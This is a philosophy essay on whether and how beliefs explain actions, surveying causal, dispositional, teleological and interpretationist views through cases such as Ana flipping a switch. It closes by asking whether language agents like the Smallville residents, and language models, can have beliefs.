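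Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in "Program Explanation" (1990), accept that a property can explain an event without producing it. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the bonds in the glass. The water's temperature did not help break them, but it made it practically certain that some molecules or other would have enough energy to do so. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the cracking, as a computer program ensures that certain things happen without itself doing the electrical work.

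They treat belief in the same way. Given Ana's desire and her other beliefs, her belief that the switch controls the boiler ensures that she is in some brain state or other that will move her hand to the switch. This avoids the conflict in Kim's argument because the belief and the brain state do not both produce the movement. It also explains how a complete account of her neurons could omit the fact that she would still have flipped the switch if her neurons had been arranged a little differently and she had had the same belief.

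But a belief can ensure that an action has some cause without being the belief the person acted on. Ana's belief about the dog might also ensure that she is in some state apt to move her hand to the switch. To say which belief she acted on, Jackson and Pettit would need to add that the state underlying that belief produced the movement. They would then have to rely on ordinary causation, which content was supposed to play no part in.

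Baker's test for causal explanation uses counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, one occurrence causally explains another if, in the circumstances, the second would not have happened without the first and was bound to happen given the first. If Ana had not believed that the switch controlled the boiler, she would not have flipped it. Given that she did believe this, was cold and had no objection to flipping the switch, she was bound to flip it. By this test, her belief causally explains her action, however the belief is related to her brain.

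The climber's case also passes Baker's test. If he had not believed that loosening his hold would save him, he would have kept his nerve, and given how the belief affected him, his hold was bound to loosen. The test may well show that beliefs are causally relevant, which is what Baker needs against Sehon, but it doesn't distinguish acting on a belief from merely being affected by it. Sayre-McCord also doubts that passing such a counterfactual test is enough to show that a disputed property explains anything.

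### Changing only Ana's belief

James Woodward's interventionism, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), makes the counterfactuals more exact. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in some way, without changing anything else that matters, would change the second. Such a change, which Woodward calls an intervention, must override whatever normally determines the first thing and affect the second only through the first. Scientists try to intervene in this way when they assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo.

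To test whether Ana's belief about the switch caused her to flip it, we should change that belief and leave everything else as it was. An electrician might tell her, whether or not it is true, that the switch controls only a lamp. She must still be cold, want the house warm, like the dog's company and believe that the click brings it downstairs. We should also check that the visit doesn't stop her flipping the switch, perhaps by having the same electrician visit on another evening and talk about the doorbell.

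We can then compare what she would do if she were acting for one purpose or the other:

| Change in Ana's beliefs | If she acts only for the heat | If she acts only for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| She stops believing that the switch controls the boiler | She leaves the switch alone | She flips it |
| She stops believing that the click brings the dog | She flips it | She leaves it alone |
| She comes to believe that the next switch along controls the boiler instead | She flips the next switch | She flips the original switch |

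The last row tests whether the content of her means-end belief determines what she does. The climber would fail the equivalent test with the catch on his harness.

Interventions also suggest an answer to Schwitzgebel's question. If Cynthia learned that the beer was Pabst and not Lucky Lager, she would presumably still get up, but if she learned that there was no beer, she would stay on the couch. "She believed that there was beer in the fridge" therefore mentions what made the difference and omits the irrelevant brand. Stephen Yablo argued in "Mental Causation" (1992) that a cause should be proportional to its effect in this way. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle because it is red, not because it is scarlet. We can judge descriptions of Cynthia's belief by this standard without knowing which sentence, if any, is written in her head.

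The same approach shows why Putnam's doubles are a misleading test. Content can make a difference to action even if some changes in content do not. A thirsty woman might move in the same way if her belief about water were replaced with one about another liquid that looks and tastes the same, but she would move differently if it were replaced with the belief that the tap supplies petrol.

Kim's argument is harder to answer in this way. A follower of Kim will say that changing Ana's belief also changes her brain, and that the change in her brain is what stops her hand. To test whether the belief itself makes a difference, we would have to change it while keeping her brain exactly the same. Woodward replies that this test is unfair, because it is impossible if beliefs depend on brains. Similarly, nobody can change a team's total score while keeping every player's score the same, but it doesn't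 follow that the total had nothing to do with the team's promotion.

Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition seems to require the impossible test. An intervention on Ana's belief was supposed to affect her hand only through the belief, but it also changes her brain. Woodward has since revised the definition so that a change in what the belief depends on does not count as a separate route to the effect. The revision is reasonable if we want to know what makes a difference to what people do. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect, because it assumes that the belief and the brain state are not rival causes.

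Selection raises a further problem, even for people who accept Woodward's view of causation. The table assumes that if one of Ana's beliefs changed, she would not act on the other instead. Capraru makes a similar assumption about Amelie. He says that if we removed her reason to meet Carol and left her reason to meet Steve, then other things being equal she would not go to Chicago. But she might still go, because people whose first plan falls through often find their second reason good enough. Likewise, once the electrician has told Ana about the lamp, she might flip the switch for the dog. Changing her belief about the boiler would then make no difference to whether she flipped it, although it was the belief she had acted on.

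Philosophers know this problem from cases with a backup assassin, who would have fired if the first had not. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that the backup did not fire, and ask what would have happened if the first assassin had not fired either. The victim would have lived, so the first assassin caused the death. Likewise, we should ask what Ana would have done without her belief about the boiler if her belief about the dog had still not moved her. She would have left the switch alone, so the test correctly counts her belief about the boiler as a cause of what she did.

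With the assassins, however, we can look at the backup's gun to find out that he did not fire. To treat Ana's case the same way, we need to know that her belief about the dog was not leading her to act, which is part of what we were trying to explain. A causal theorist has to find an equivalent of the gun, a step between having a belief and acting that occurred with one belief but not the other. Davidson might look for it in what Ana noticed and put together just before she moved, and Fodor in which representations her mind retrieved. If such steps exist, the causal account gives a clear meaning to the claim that Ana acted because of one belief and not the other.

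## Explaining actions by purposes and reasons instead of dispositions or causes

A causal theorist identifies the belief Ana acted on by looking for a step that led from it to the movement of her hand. Other philosophers think this search is misguided. They hold that we explain why Ana flipped the switch by giving her purpose or reason, which is different from citing a disposition or an ordinary cause. They still have to answer Davidson's challenge by saying what makes it true that she flipped the switch for the heat, when she would also have liked the dog's company.

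### Purposes without causes

George Wilson (*The Intentionality of Human Action*, 1989) and Sehon think that teleological explanations, such as "Ana flipped the switch in order to heat the house", do not depend on causal ones. Wilson does not deny that reasons are causes in some sense, because he thinks "cause" has several uses, as Speaks points out in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* (2004). Sehon accepts that events in Ana's brain moved her hand, but he thinks we answer a different question when we say what she was trying to achieve.

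Belief still has a role. Wilson takes it to be a fundamental fact about agents that they won't try to do something unless they believe it will or might promote one of their aims. Sehon thinks we identify a person's purpose by finding the interpretation that makes the person most rational. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, explains that we ask whether the act was a good way to achieve the proposed purpose, and whether the purpose was worth achieving, given the person's situation and what they believed and wanted. Flipping the switch was a sensible way for Ana to try to warm the house only because she believed it controlled the boiler, so her belief helps to show what she was aiming at.

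This account easily explains mistakes. In Löhrer's example, Sally presses a key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key is an effective way to delete the file, but people who know Sally know that she cares about the paper and doesn't act rashly. Her purpose is to save the file, and pressing the key makes sense if she thinks it will do that.

Teleologists connect an action to its purpose by appealing to what the agent would have done if the means had been different. Löhrer went to a café to meet friends, and if meeting them had required going to the cinema, he would have gone there. If Ana had thought that the next switch along controlled the boiler, she would have flipped that one. The explanation is also informative for this reason, since a listener who knows her purpose can predict what else she would do to achieve it.

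It is harder to tell which of several possible purposes an agent acted for. In an example from a review of Sehon's later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Joe turns up his radio, perhaps to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Sehon would ask whether Joe would still have turned it up if his wife had been out shopping. But even if he would have, he may have done it to annoy her. Ana's wish for the dog's company raised the same difficulty for Woodward's test.

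Sehon thinks the basic fact is that Joe directed his behaviour at annoying his wife. This fact explains what Joe would have done in other circumstances, and Sehon does not think that such counterfactuals make an explanation true. Löhrer says the debate then reaches a stalemate, with a causal fact on one side and a teleological fact on the other. He adds that causal theorists have not explained what it is for a reason to cause an action "in the right way". They can't observe the causes of a particular action either, he says, so they have to use the same evidence as everyone else.

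The causal account has a slight advantage, however, because we understand causation from many other cases and have some idea what a step from one belief to an action would be like. "She directed the act at heating the house" comes close to repeating what we wanted to explain. Löhrer's method of choosing the most valuable purpose can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that Ana would have valued the dog's company more than warmth this evening, but she never thought of it. Löhrer could reply that we must consider what she had in mind. That seems right, but then we are using her thoughts just before she moved to select the purpose, and a causal theorist would point to the same thoughts.

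Teleologists also have to answer Capraru's question about why people so often do what they have reason to do. Sehon says that each such act has its own physical causes, but that these causes have nothing in common that physics could describe. He accepts people's general rationality as a basic fact that we cannot explain further. Capraru replies that physics has no general description of natural selection either, but nobody concludes that the fit between animals and their surroundings is a basic fact. Cognitive science could still provide a common causal explanation of why people act rationally.

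### Stoutland's criticism

In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland objects that many reasons are not purposes. When he waves back at a friend across the street, he is responding to something that has already happened. He comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle because she needs comforting, and he swims in the morning because he enjoys it. Stoutland thinks that describing any of these actions as a means to an end would distort it. If he is right, teleological explanations do not cover everything people do for reasons, though they may still cover Ana's case.

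He also thinks Sehon confuses describing an action with explaining it. "He was waving" describes what someone meant by moving his arm. To explain the wave, we have to add that his friend had waved first. This distinction is less clear when one act serves another. The answers to Anscombe's "Why?" questions both describe and explain. "He's filling the tank" is a wider description of what the man at the pump is doing, and it also explains why he is pumping.

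Stoutland's objection to Sehon's use of counterfactuals matters more for belief. Joan goes to the kitchen for a glass of wine, and Sehon says that we know what she would have done if she had believed there was no wine there. Stoutland finds it incredible that this is not a causal claim. Sehon can deny that it is causal because he assumes that causal explanations rely on general laws. Stoutland follows Anscombe in thinking that a cause is what an effect comes from, whether or not any law connects them. On Woodward's view, too, Joan's belief is a cause of her action if changing only that belief would change what she does. Teleologists who use such counterfactuals to explain selection and connection have therefore reintroduced causes, in at least one respectable sense of the word.

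### Norm and the Martians

Alfred Mele argues that a movement can serve an agent's purpose without being the agent's action. In his example, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and move his muscles with electrical jolts, so that his body climbs just as he intended. If he starts to change his mind, they return control to him. Yet while his body climbs, it seems that the Martians are moving him and he is doing nothing. Mele thinks teleologists need a causal condition to exclude such cases.

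Sehon replies that Norm is acting, because if Norm had been about to shoot someone, we would hold him responsible for the shooting. Sehon also imagines doctors who give Jane, whose finger is paralysed, a computerised device that detects when she is about to move the finger and moves it as she planned. He thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The review of *Free Will and Action Explanation* disputes this, arguing that the device, not Jane, moves the finger.

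This version of the case is awkward for causal theorists too, because Norm's intention does cause his movements, by way of the Martians. Causal theorists have to exclude the case as Peacocke excludes the case of his neurophysiologist, by ruling out causal chains that pass through someone else's intentions.

Two variations in the review are harder for Sehon to handle. In one, the Martians set Norm climbing before he has thought of it. Sehon says that Norm is not acting, because his astonishment at finding himself on the ladder would make no sense if climbing it were his purpose. In the other, Norm already wants to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians set him climbing before he has formed an intention to do either. His movements now serve something he wants, but it would be strange if merely having that desire made the movements the Martians caused his own action. A causal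 theorist can say that the desire makes no difference because it did not cause him to climb. Sehon could again appeal to Norm's surprise, but people can be surprised by things they do for a purpose. For example, someone deep in thought may go to the kitchen because he smells fresh cookies, and be amazed to find himself there.

### Marcus's rational causes

In *Rational Causation* (2012), Eric Marcus keeps the words "cause" and "disposition" but changes their sense. He thinks that reasons cause actions, though not in the way that a stone causes a window to break. Montmarquet's review of the book, also titled *Rational Causation*, explains that for Marcus an agent acts for a reason when she represents one thing as "to be done" because another thing is to be done. For example, Ana represents flipping the switch as to be done because heating the house is to be done, and no law of nature has to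 connect the two.

When people act for a reason, they exercise a general ability to make such connections. In another review, *Rational Causation*, Aguilera (2014) notes that Marcus describes this ability as a disposition to do one thing because one is doing something else. This disposition differs from the one Schwitzgebel would identify with Ana's belief about the switch, because she exercises the general ability whenever she acts for a reason, whatever the belief is about.

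Marcus directly answers the question about connection, because the link between the flip and the heating is part of what Ana represents. His account also makes belief explanations informative. Someone who acts for a reason can say what she is doing and why without observing herself, so when we explain her act by her reason, we learn how she understands it.

To deal with error, Marcus treats successful cases as basic. Dara, for example, is tasting all the desserts because she is reviewing the restaurant. If her newspaper has fired her and she doesn't know it, she is not reviewing the restaurant, and we have to say instead that she thinks she is. Similarly, Ana is not heating the house, so we say that she thinks she is. Marcus regards such cases as imperfect exercises of the ability that Dara exercises when she still has her job.

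Montmarquet presses Davidson's challenge. Dara may connect the tasting with her review even though her sweet tooth is what really moves her. He also adapts an example about Billy, whose sister made him believe that pork is unhealthy by whispering it to him while he slept. When asked why he believes this, Billy sincerely says that he read it in a magazine. Billy represents the magazine as his reason, but it isn't why he has the belief.

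Marcus could say that such failures do not show that successful cases need an extra ingredient. This is fair, but we still need to know what distinguishes Dara's tasting the desserts for her review from her only thinking that this is why she tastes them. We cannot answer by citing a disposition to do one thing *because* one is doing another, since this "because" is what we are trying to explain. And if we answer that the representation moved Dara in one case and not in the other, we are relying on ordinary causation again. Both reviewers also ask how rational causes work together with the physical causes that move a person's body, and Aguilera finds no answer in the book.

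### Believing as being in a position to act

Hunter rejects both the dispositional and the causal account. On his view, believing something puts a person in a position to do, think and feel things in the light of a possibility, much as being in London puts Tamar in a position to walk along Regent Street. By a possibility he means a way things are or might have been. Someone who knows that a switch controls the boiler can act in the light of that fact, while Ana, whose belief is false, can act only in the light of a possibility. Hunter can therefore explain her action by her belief without treating what she believes as a fact.

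Hunter also denies that a belief is an item in the mind. We can count the things Jones believes, but it makes no sense to ask how many believings she has that the streetcar stops at Garden Avenue, the way we might ask how many lungs she has. If he is right, beliefs are not objects that push people into action. But believing could still have a causal role. A road's being slippery can help to explain why a car skidded, even though we can't count slipperinesses either.

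Hunter's account of practical reasoning connects acts with purposes through the agent's beliefs. Someone thinks that protein would be good for her health and that eating this tofu would give her some, so she eats it. Hunter holds that to want something is to lack what one needs to be good in some way, and people can be wrong about what they lack. We explain the action by what the agent thinks she needs and how she thinks she can get it. Hearing what Ana believed is informative because we learn which considerations she could act on, whether in flipping a switch or in deciding to put on a sweater.

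But Ana's position also allows her to flip the switch for the dog. We can't tell from what Ana believes which belief she acted on, just as we can't tell from Tamar's being in London whether she walks along Regent Street for the shops or for the exercise. Hunter's best answer is that people who act rationally know at least something about what they are doing and why.

Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds a fuller version of this answer in Anscombe. On this version, someone acting for a reason knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself, and the reason she acts for is the one that belongs to this practical knowledge. Anscombe calls such knowledge "the cause of what it understands", but Kietzmann takes her to mean mainly that it makes the action the kind of action it is.

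Self-deception is a problem for this proposal. Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial difficulty, and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her. In fact he wants to appear generous, but he can't admit this to himself. Davidson can say that Adrian's wish to help would justify the gift but that his wish to appear generous caused it. If practical knowledge determined Adrian's reason, he couldn't be wrong about it in this way. Ana's account of why she flipped the switch is normally excellent evidence, but Adrian's case suggests that it doesn't make the explanation true.

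### Belief as part of a pattern

Interpretationists think that to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that we can best make sense of by attributing that belief. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use its physical makeup, assume that it works as designed, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. He calls the third the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs.

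Dennett imagines beings who could predict from physics alone every movement a stockbroker makes in ordering some shares. They would still miss something if they did not see that many other movements, such as dialling a different phone or writing a letter, would have placed the same order. This is his answer to the demand for information. "She believed that the switch controls the boiler" identifies a pattern that would have remained if Ana had used her other hand. The pattern can include mistakes if they make sense given what the person has seen and heard. Ana's means-end belief connects the flip with the heating because it makes flipping the switch reasonable for someone who wants a warm house.

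Stueber (2019) notes in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* that Davidson's later work is also interpretationist. Davidson argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only by finding them largely consistent and largely right about the world. He still thought that the reason someone acted on must be a cause. But Kietzmann argues that this claim plays no part in Davidson's account of interpretation. To find out someone's reason, an interpreter looks for the one that best fits the situation and whatever else she knows about the person, and never has to identify a cause.

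The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright went further, holding that the reason a person acted on simply is the one in light of which we understand the action. A good interpretation should agree with what the agent would say about the action and fit the agent's character and history. When these requirements conflict, as they do for Adrian, interpreters try to reach agreement with him, perhaps after a long discussion or even therapy. Von Wright thinks that if Adrian comes to accept their view, he makes a new connection between his reason and his act rather than discovering one that already existed.

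Kietzmann is right that interpreters rarely look for causes, but reasons could still be causes. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but the illness is measles because of the virus, not the rash. Capraru objects that views like von Wright's cannot explain why we can predict what people will do from their reasons before anyone interprets the action. He adds that two interpreters with different information might make best sense of a crime in different ways, and it would be unjust if the criminal's motive depended on whom we asked.

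Dennett can answer the point about prediction, because he holds that a good interpretation must predict behaviour. To test whether Ana acted for the heat, he could ask what she would do if an electrician explained the wiring or if the dog were away. But the pattern then consists largely of what she is disposed to do, so his view is close to a dispositional account that uses rationality to determine which dispositions belong together.

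Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes fit a person's behaviour equally well, and that no further fact then settles which is right. This is plausible when someone's motives are thoroughly mixed, but less plausible if Ana thought about the cold as she reached for the switch and never thought about the dog. An interpretationist could include her thoughts in the pattern. But the natural reason to give those thoughts more weight in explaining this action than her readiness to call the dog is that they led her to flip the switch.

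### If facts explain actions, what explains Ana's?

False belief raises a problem for philosophers who think that people's reasons are facts. They can say that a skater keeps to the edge for the reason that the ice is thin, which is a fact about the ice, not the skater's mind. But if Ana flips a switch because she falsely believes that doing so will heat the house, no fact about the switch could be her reason.

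John Hyman, in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), holds that to know something is to be able to act, think and feel for the reason that it is so. On his view, only a fact that a person knows can be the person's reason. Ana knows no such fact about the switch, so we have to explain her action by saying that she believed it controlled the boiler. This is reasonable, but we still need to explain how that belief explains her action, and explanations by known facts don't tell us that, even if they are more basic.

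Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), holds that something false can explain an action. On his reading, "She flipped it because she believed that it controls the boiler" means "She flipped it because, as she believed, it controls the boiler." The mention of her belief is only a comment on the explanation. Dancy contrasts this with a climber who believes that a cliff is crumbling and avoids it because he knows that the belief would make him nervous enough to fall. This climber's reason is that he has the belief, but such cases are unusual.

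Stoutland's view is close to Dancy's. He describes Klaus, who gives money to a beggar because she is poor, although she may be rich and only pretending. Stoutland says Klaus gave her the money because, as he saw it, she needed it.

In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Stout (2004) replies to Dancy that a true explanation must cite truths. He thinks Dancy's view seems more plausible than it is because we easily move from "the reason she did it" to "her reason for doing it". The second phrase can mean what she took to be the reason, which can be false.

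Stout nevertheless agrees with Dancy that a person's reason is not usually a fact about their own mind. For example, a football referee should blow the final whistle when 90 minutes of play are over. If the rule were to blow it when he *believes* that they are over, a referee who stopped the match after 85 minutes, thinking that 90 had passed, would have followed the rule correctly. Stout concludes that the referee's belief does not justify blowing the whistle. To say that he believed the time was up is to say that he was working on that assumption.

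On this proposal, Ana acts on a way of deciding what to do that assumes the switch controls the boiler. Her belief is a fact about how she acts, not evidence she considers. This explains why she would mention the boiler and not her state of mind if we asked why she flipped the switch. The proposal also gives a true explanation of her action, because she was in fact making that assumption.

Stout's account still relies on causes. He says that the way of justifying an action on which someone relies is "causally operative", and this is what would separate Ana's assumption about the boiler from her assumption about the dog. In his earlier *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), Stout argued that teleological explanations are causal because they can answer the question of what made an action happen, and that what a person intends depends on what they would do in an indefinite number of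 hypothetical situations. His teleological account therefore uses both causes and something very like dispositions. It differs from Davidson's mainly in starting with behaviour that adapts to what there is reason to do, and in explaining beliefs and intentions by their place in that behaviour.

### Two kinds of purposive action

In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill suggests that teleologists and their opponents may be describing different kinds of action. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. He may do this because she likes lilies or because she appreciates any flowers. We cannot tell which from his purpose alone, just as we could not tell from Ana's wanting heat whether she was relying on the boiler or on an electric heater in the hall.

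Butterfill describes two views of what makes Sarah's liking lilies Ashwin's reason for buying them. On the teleological view, it is his reason if his action normally achieves its purpose only when the recipient likes lilies. For Ruth Millikan, this depends on history. Buying lilies has cheered people up because they liked lilies, and those successes explain why Ashwin buys them now. For Stout, it depends on what the action is suited to bring about. On what Butterfill calls the mentalist view, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because of something in his state of mind, such as a belief that he acts on. The two sides could agree about Ashwin's reason in every case and disagree only about what makes it his reason.

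Butterfill applies the teleological explanation to actions that people do without being aware of their reasons, and the mentalist explanation to actions that they do partly because they are aware of their reasons. In one example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. At first, she knows her purpose but not why a kiss should console him. Once she has worked this out, she keeps kissing him, partly because she understands why it helps. Similarly, we may run for a bus without considering whether we hope to reach it before it leaves or hope that the driver will see us and wait.

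Butterfill argues that in the second kind of action, the agent must see how the content of the belief could justify the action. Acting on the belief is not enough. For example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him, and he can't help showing her special favour because he believes that she is rich. But he also believes that favouritism does not impress rich people. His belief that she is rich moves him to act, but he does not see her wealth as a reason for acting.

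The mentalist explanation fits Ana, since she can say how flipping the switch was supposed to heat the house. Millikan's historical explanation would not fit her, because flipping this switch has never heated anything. If the switch had worked for years, Ana might have come to flip it on cold evenings without thinking about the boiler. Those past successes might then explain her flipping it better than any belief about how the switch works.

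But Ayesha's first kiss does not show that people can act for a purpose without a means-end belief. It came to her instinctively that kissing Tom would console him, though she had no belief about why it would. The person running for the bus presumably also thinks that running gives a better chance of catching it than walking, but may not be counting on either speed or a kind driver in particular. In both cases a means-end belief can connect the act with its purpose even if the agent has no view about how the means would work.

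## What each account implies about artificial systems

A thermostat could do Ana's job, switching the boiler on when the hall gets cold and off when it is warm enough. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a machine this simple can have beliefs. The three he ascribed to it are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right.

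McCarthy thought it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the attribution gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such an attribution is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. We do not need it for a thermostat, because we know how thermostats work. It helps most with machines whose workings we know little about.

McCarthy also considered a program whose complete code we have. We could find out everything it would do by simulating it and its surroundings, without referring to beliefs. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and some general truths about the program's behaviour might not follow from any finite number of simulations. Someone repairing a program can often diagnose a false belief before looking for the code responsible. McCarthy says that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines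 come from limits on what people can find out. These reasons show that it is useful to talk about a machine's beliefs, but not that the beliefs explain what it does.

The thermostat's belief explains very little. It can be false, since a cold draught on the sensor can make the thermostat switch on the boiler in a warm house. But the thermostat has only one way to heat the house, so there is no choice of means for a means-end belief to explain. If someone disconnected the boiler, the thermostat would go on switching as before, whereas Ana would look for another way to get warm.

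### An agent that plans a party

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are language agents. A language agent is a program that uses a language model, often with memory and tools, to plan and carry out tasks. The language model itself is trained to predict how a text continues. In Smallville it was GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Each resident starts with a short written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how the program then runs a resident's life:

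1. It records what is happening around the resident as English sentences in a file, the "memory stream".
2. It uses the language model to score these memories for importance and to pick out the ones that matter in the present situation.
3. It asks the model for more general conclusions, such as what the resident values.
4. Each day it has the model write a detailed plan, which also goes into the file. The plan guides what the resident does, and the model can revise it if something unexpected happens.

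One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident met everyone else in the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in its plans.

We can ask Anscombe's "Why?" questions about this behaviour. The resident called on a neighbour to invite them to the party, and it invited them so that they would come. Each step seems to need a means-end belief, such as the belief that people are more likely to come if they are invited. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost every leading theory of belief implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

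### Beliefs in a file

The case for belief seems easiest to make on the representationalist account. Fodor required beliefs to be true or false, to have effects, and to behave roughly as everyday psychology predicts. The sentences in the memory stream are true or false, and they affect what the resident does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the agent's language of thought as English.

But suppose Ana sticks a label reading "boiler" above her switch. The label is true or false and affects what she does, but it is not one of her beliefs. It works only because somebody reads and understands it. The memory stream likewise works only through the language model. A representationalist could reply that the stream and the model form a single system. Andy Clark and David Chalmers similarly argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a forgetful man's notebook can hold some of his beliefs.

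That reply is reasonable, but it raises the question of what the model contributes. The file doesn't need to include the fact that invitations bring people to parties, because the model can supply this from its training on human writing. The belief that connects the visits with the party may therefore be missing from the file, and a representationalist would have to look for it inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models contain representations of the world, but they think it less clear that these guide behaviour as beliefs do.

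Another difficulty is that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test for desire may not distinguish desiring something from believing that one desires it. They suggest that the agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that...". But "You desire that there be a party" states that the agent has a desire, so by their test for belief it would also give the agent a belief about its desires. People can have such beliefs without the desires, like McGinn's applicant to medical school, who wrongly thinks he wants to be a doctor. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the same sentence plays both roles, because the program also uses it to make plans. If so, the sentence is a desire because of how the program uses it, not because of its content.

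Some representationalists would have another reason to deny that the agent has beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think beliefs form automatically, grow stronger with repetition, and make people uncomfortable when evidence goes against them. A text file has none of these features. That matters only if their account is meant to cover belief in general, not just human belief.

The file does help with selection, because it records part of the step from a belief to an action. If the program never passed a certain memory to the model that day, the resident did not act on it. But the program passes many memories at once, and the record doesn't show which of them affected the plan. A researcher could find out by deleting only one sentence and running the day again, a test that nobody can do so cleanly with Ana.

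### Patterns of behaviour and puppets

Dispositionalists and interpretationists do not need to open the file. A follower of Stalnaker would ask only whether the resident is disposed to act as we would expect from its supposed beliefs and desires. An interpretationist would add that its behaviour is hard to make sense of without those beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal of a party, little unifies the resident's many conversations.

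One successful party is weak evidence of a disposition, though. We would also want to know what the resident would do if a neighbour said that the venue was closed on the 14th, or that everyone had already heard about the party. The way the program works gives some reason to think the plan would change. Even then, the conclusion that the resident has beliefs would be less striking than it sounds, because these theories require so little for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's view a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs too.

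Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do suggest one condition, that a thing has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without citing someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This rules out a marionette, even one that moves exactly like someone with beliefs, because we explain everything it does by what the puppeteer thinks about its movements. It also rules out characters in a novel whose author works out what each of them would do. The party planner seems to meet this condition, since Park's team gave it a goal but did not think up its conversations.

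However, the resident is much like a character in that novel. The program gives the language model a description of the resident, and the model writes what the resident does next. If the model has beliefs about what this resident would do, then the resident looks like its puppet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of the resident and not a separate author, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex. That would be more convincing if the same model did not also write what everyone else in the town does.

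Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, discusses the related view that language models only play roles, so we should talk about their beliefs as we talk about a film character's. He objects that we explain an actor's angry performance by a real intention to seem angry. If nobody is playing the role, it is unclear why treating the system as a believer predicts its behaviour so well. One possible answer is that human writing contains enough patterns of human action for a program to combine. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealists' game of "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result can make sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early language models but not later ones, which keep to consistent aims while taking in new information and cooperating with others.

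If Shevlin is right, something has beliefs, but it may be the model rather than the character. The difference matters because the belief that the party is on the 14th can explain why the resident called on a neighbour only if it belongs to whatever produced the visit.

### Purposes and reasons in Smallville

A teleological theorist such as Sehon would ask what the resident's behaviour was directed at. If everyone in Smallville read a notice board and the resident put up a notice instead of going from door to door, that would be good evidence that it was acting for the sake of the party, whatever was going on inside the program.

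But we also say that a thermostat switches on the boiler in order to warm the house, and we usually mean only that its makers built it to do so. The teleologist has to distinguish an agent's own purposes from the purposes other people have for it. Park's team wanted to simulate human behaviour, and the resident's visits served that aim too, but the team would have had its simulation even if the party had failed. If the resident changed its methods whenever they stopped helping the party, its behaviour would be directed at the party rather than the simulation. Sehon would also ask whether the purpose was worth achieving from the agent's point of view, and we have little evidence of that beyond a few lines of backstory.

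Hunter's account is harder to apply. On his view, the sentences in the file would not be beliefs, though they might help put the resident in a position to act on what they describe. They could do so only if the resident can act for reasons. An agent that can act for reasons should know something about why it is acting. If a neighbour asked the resident why it had visited, it would probably mention the party. That answer need not be made up afterwards, because the same stored plan could have produced both the visit and the answer.

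His account of wanting is a bigger obstacle, because it ties what an agent wants to what it needs, and it is hard to say what a resident of Smallville needs. Someone who accepts his view could reasonably conclude that the resident does not act for reasons, even if its behaviour is just what we would expect of someone who did.

### Belief and "belief*"

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends the view that what someone believes depends only on "superficial" facts, which we can observe fairly readily, and not on how their brain or program is built. These facts include conscious experience as well as behaviour, as in his earlier account of belief. An alien with utterly different insides would therefore believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it was disposed to speak, act and feel like people who believe this. Schwitzgebel argues that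 these dispositions are what we care about when we ask what a friend thinks of dungarees.

On Schwitzgebel's account, a machine that has no experiences is at best an in-between case of a believer. But he expects people will want to talk about what machines believe without first settling whether they are conscious. He introduces "belief*" for a state that requires the right behaviour and the right connections with other such states, but no experience. A language model believes* something if it reliably says so when asked and when the subject is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and continues to do so unless it gets new evidence.

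In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought the models of that time gave too few stable answers to have beliefs* about such matters, though they probably did have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. He did not expect any exact test of where models' beliefs* end, and the great improvement in models since then has not provided one.

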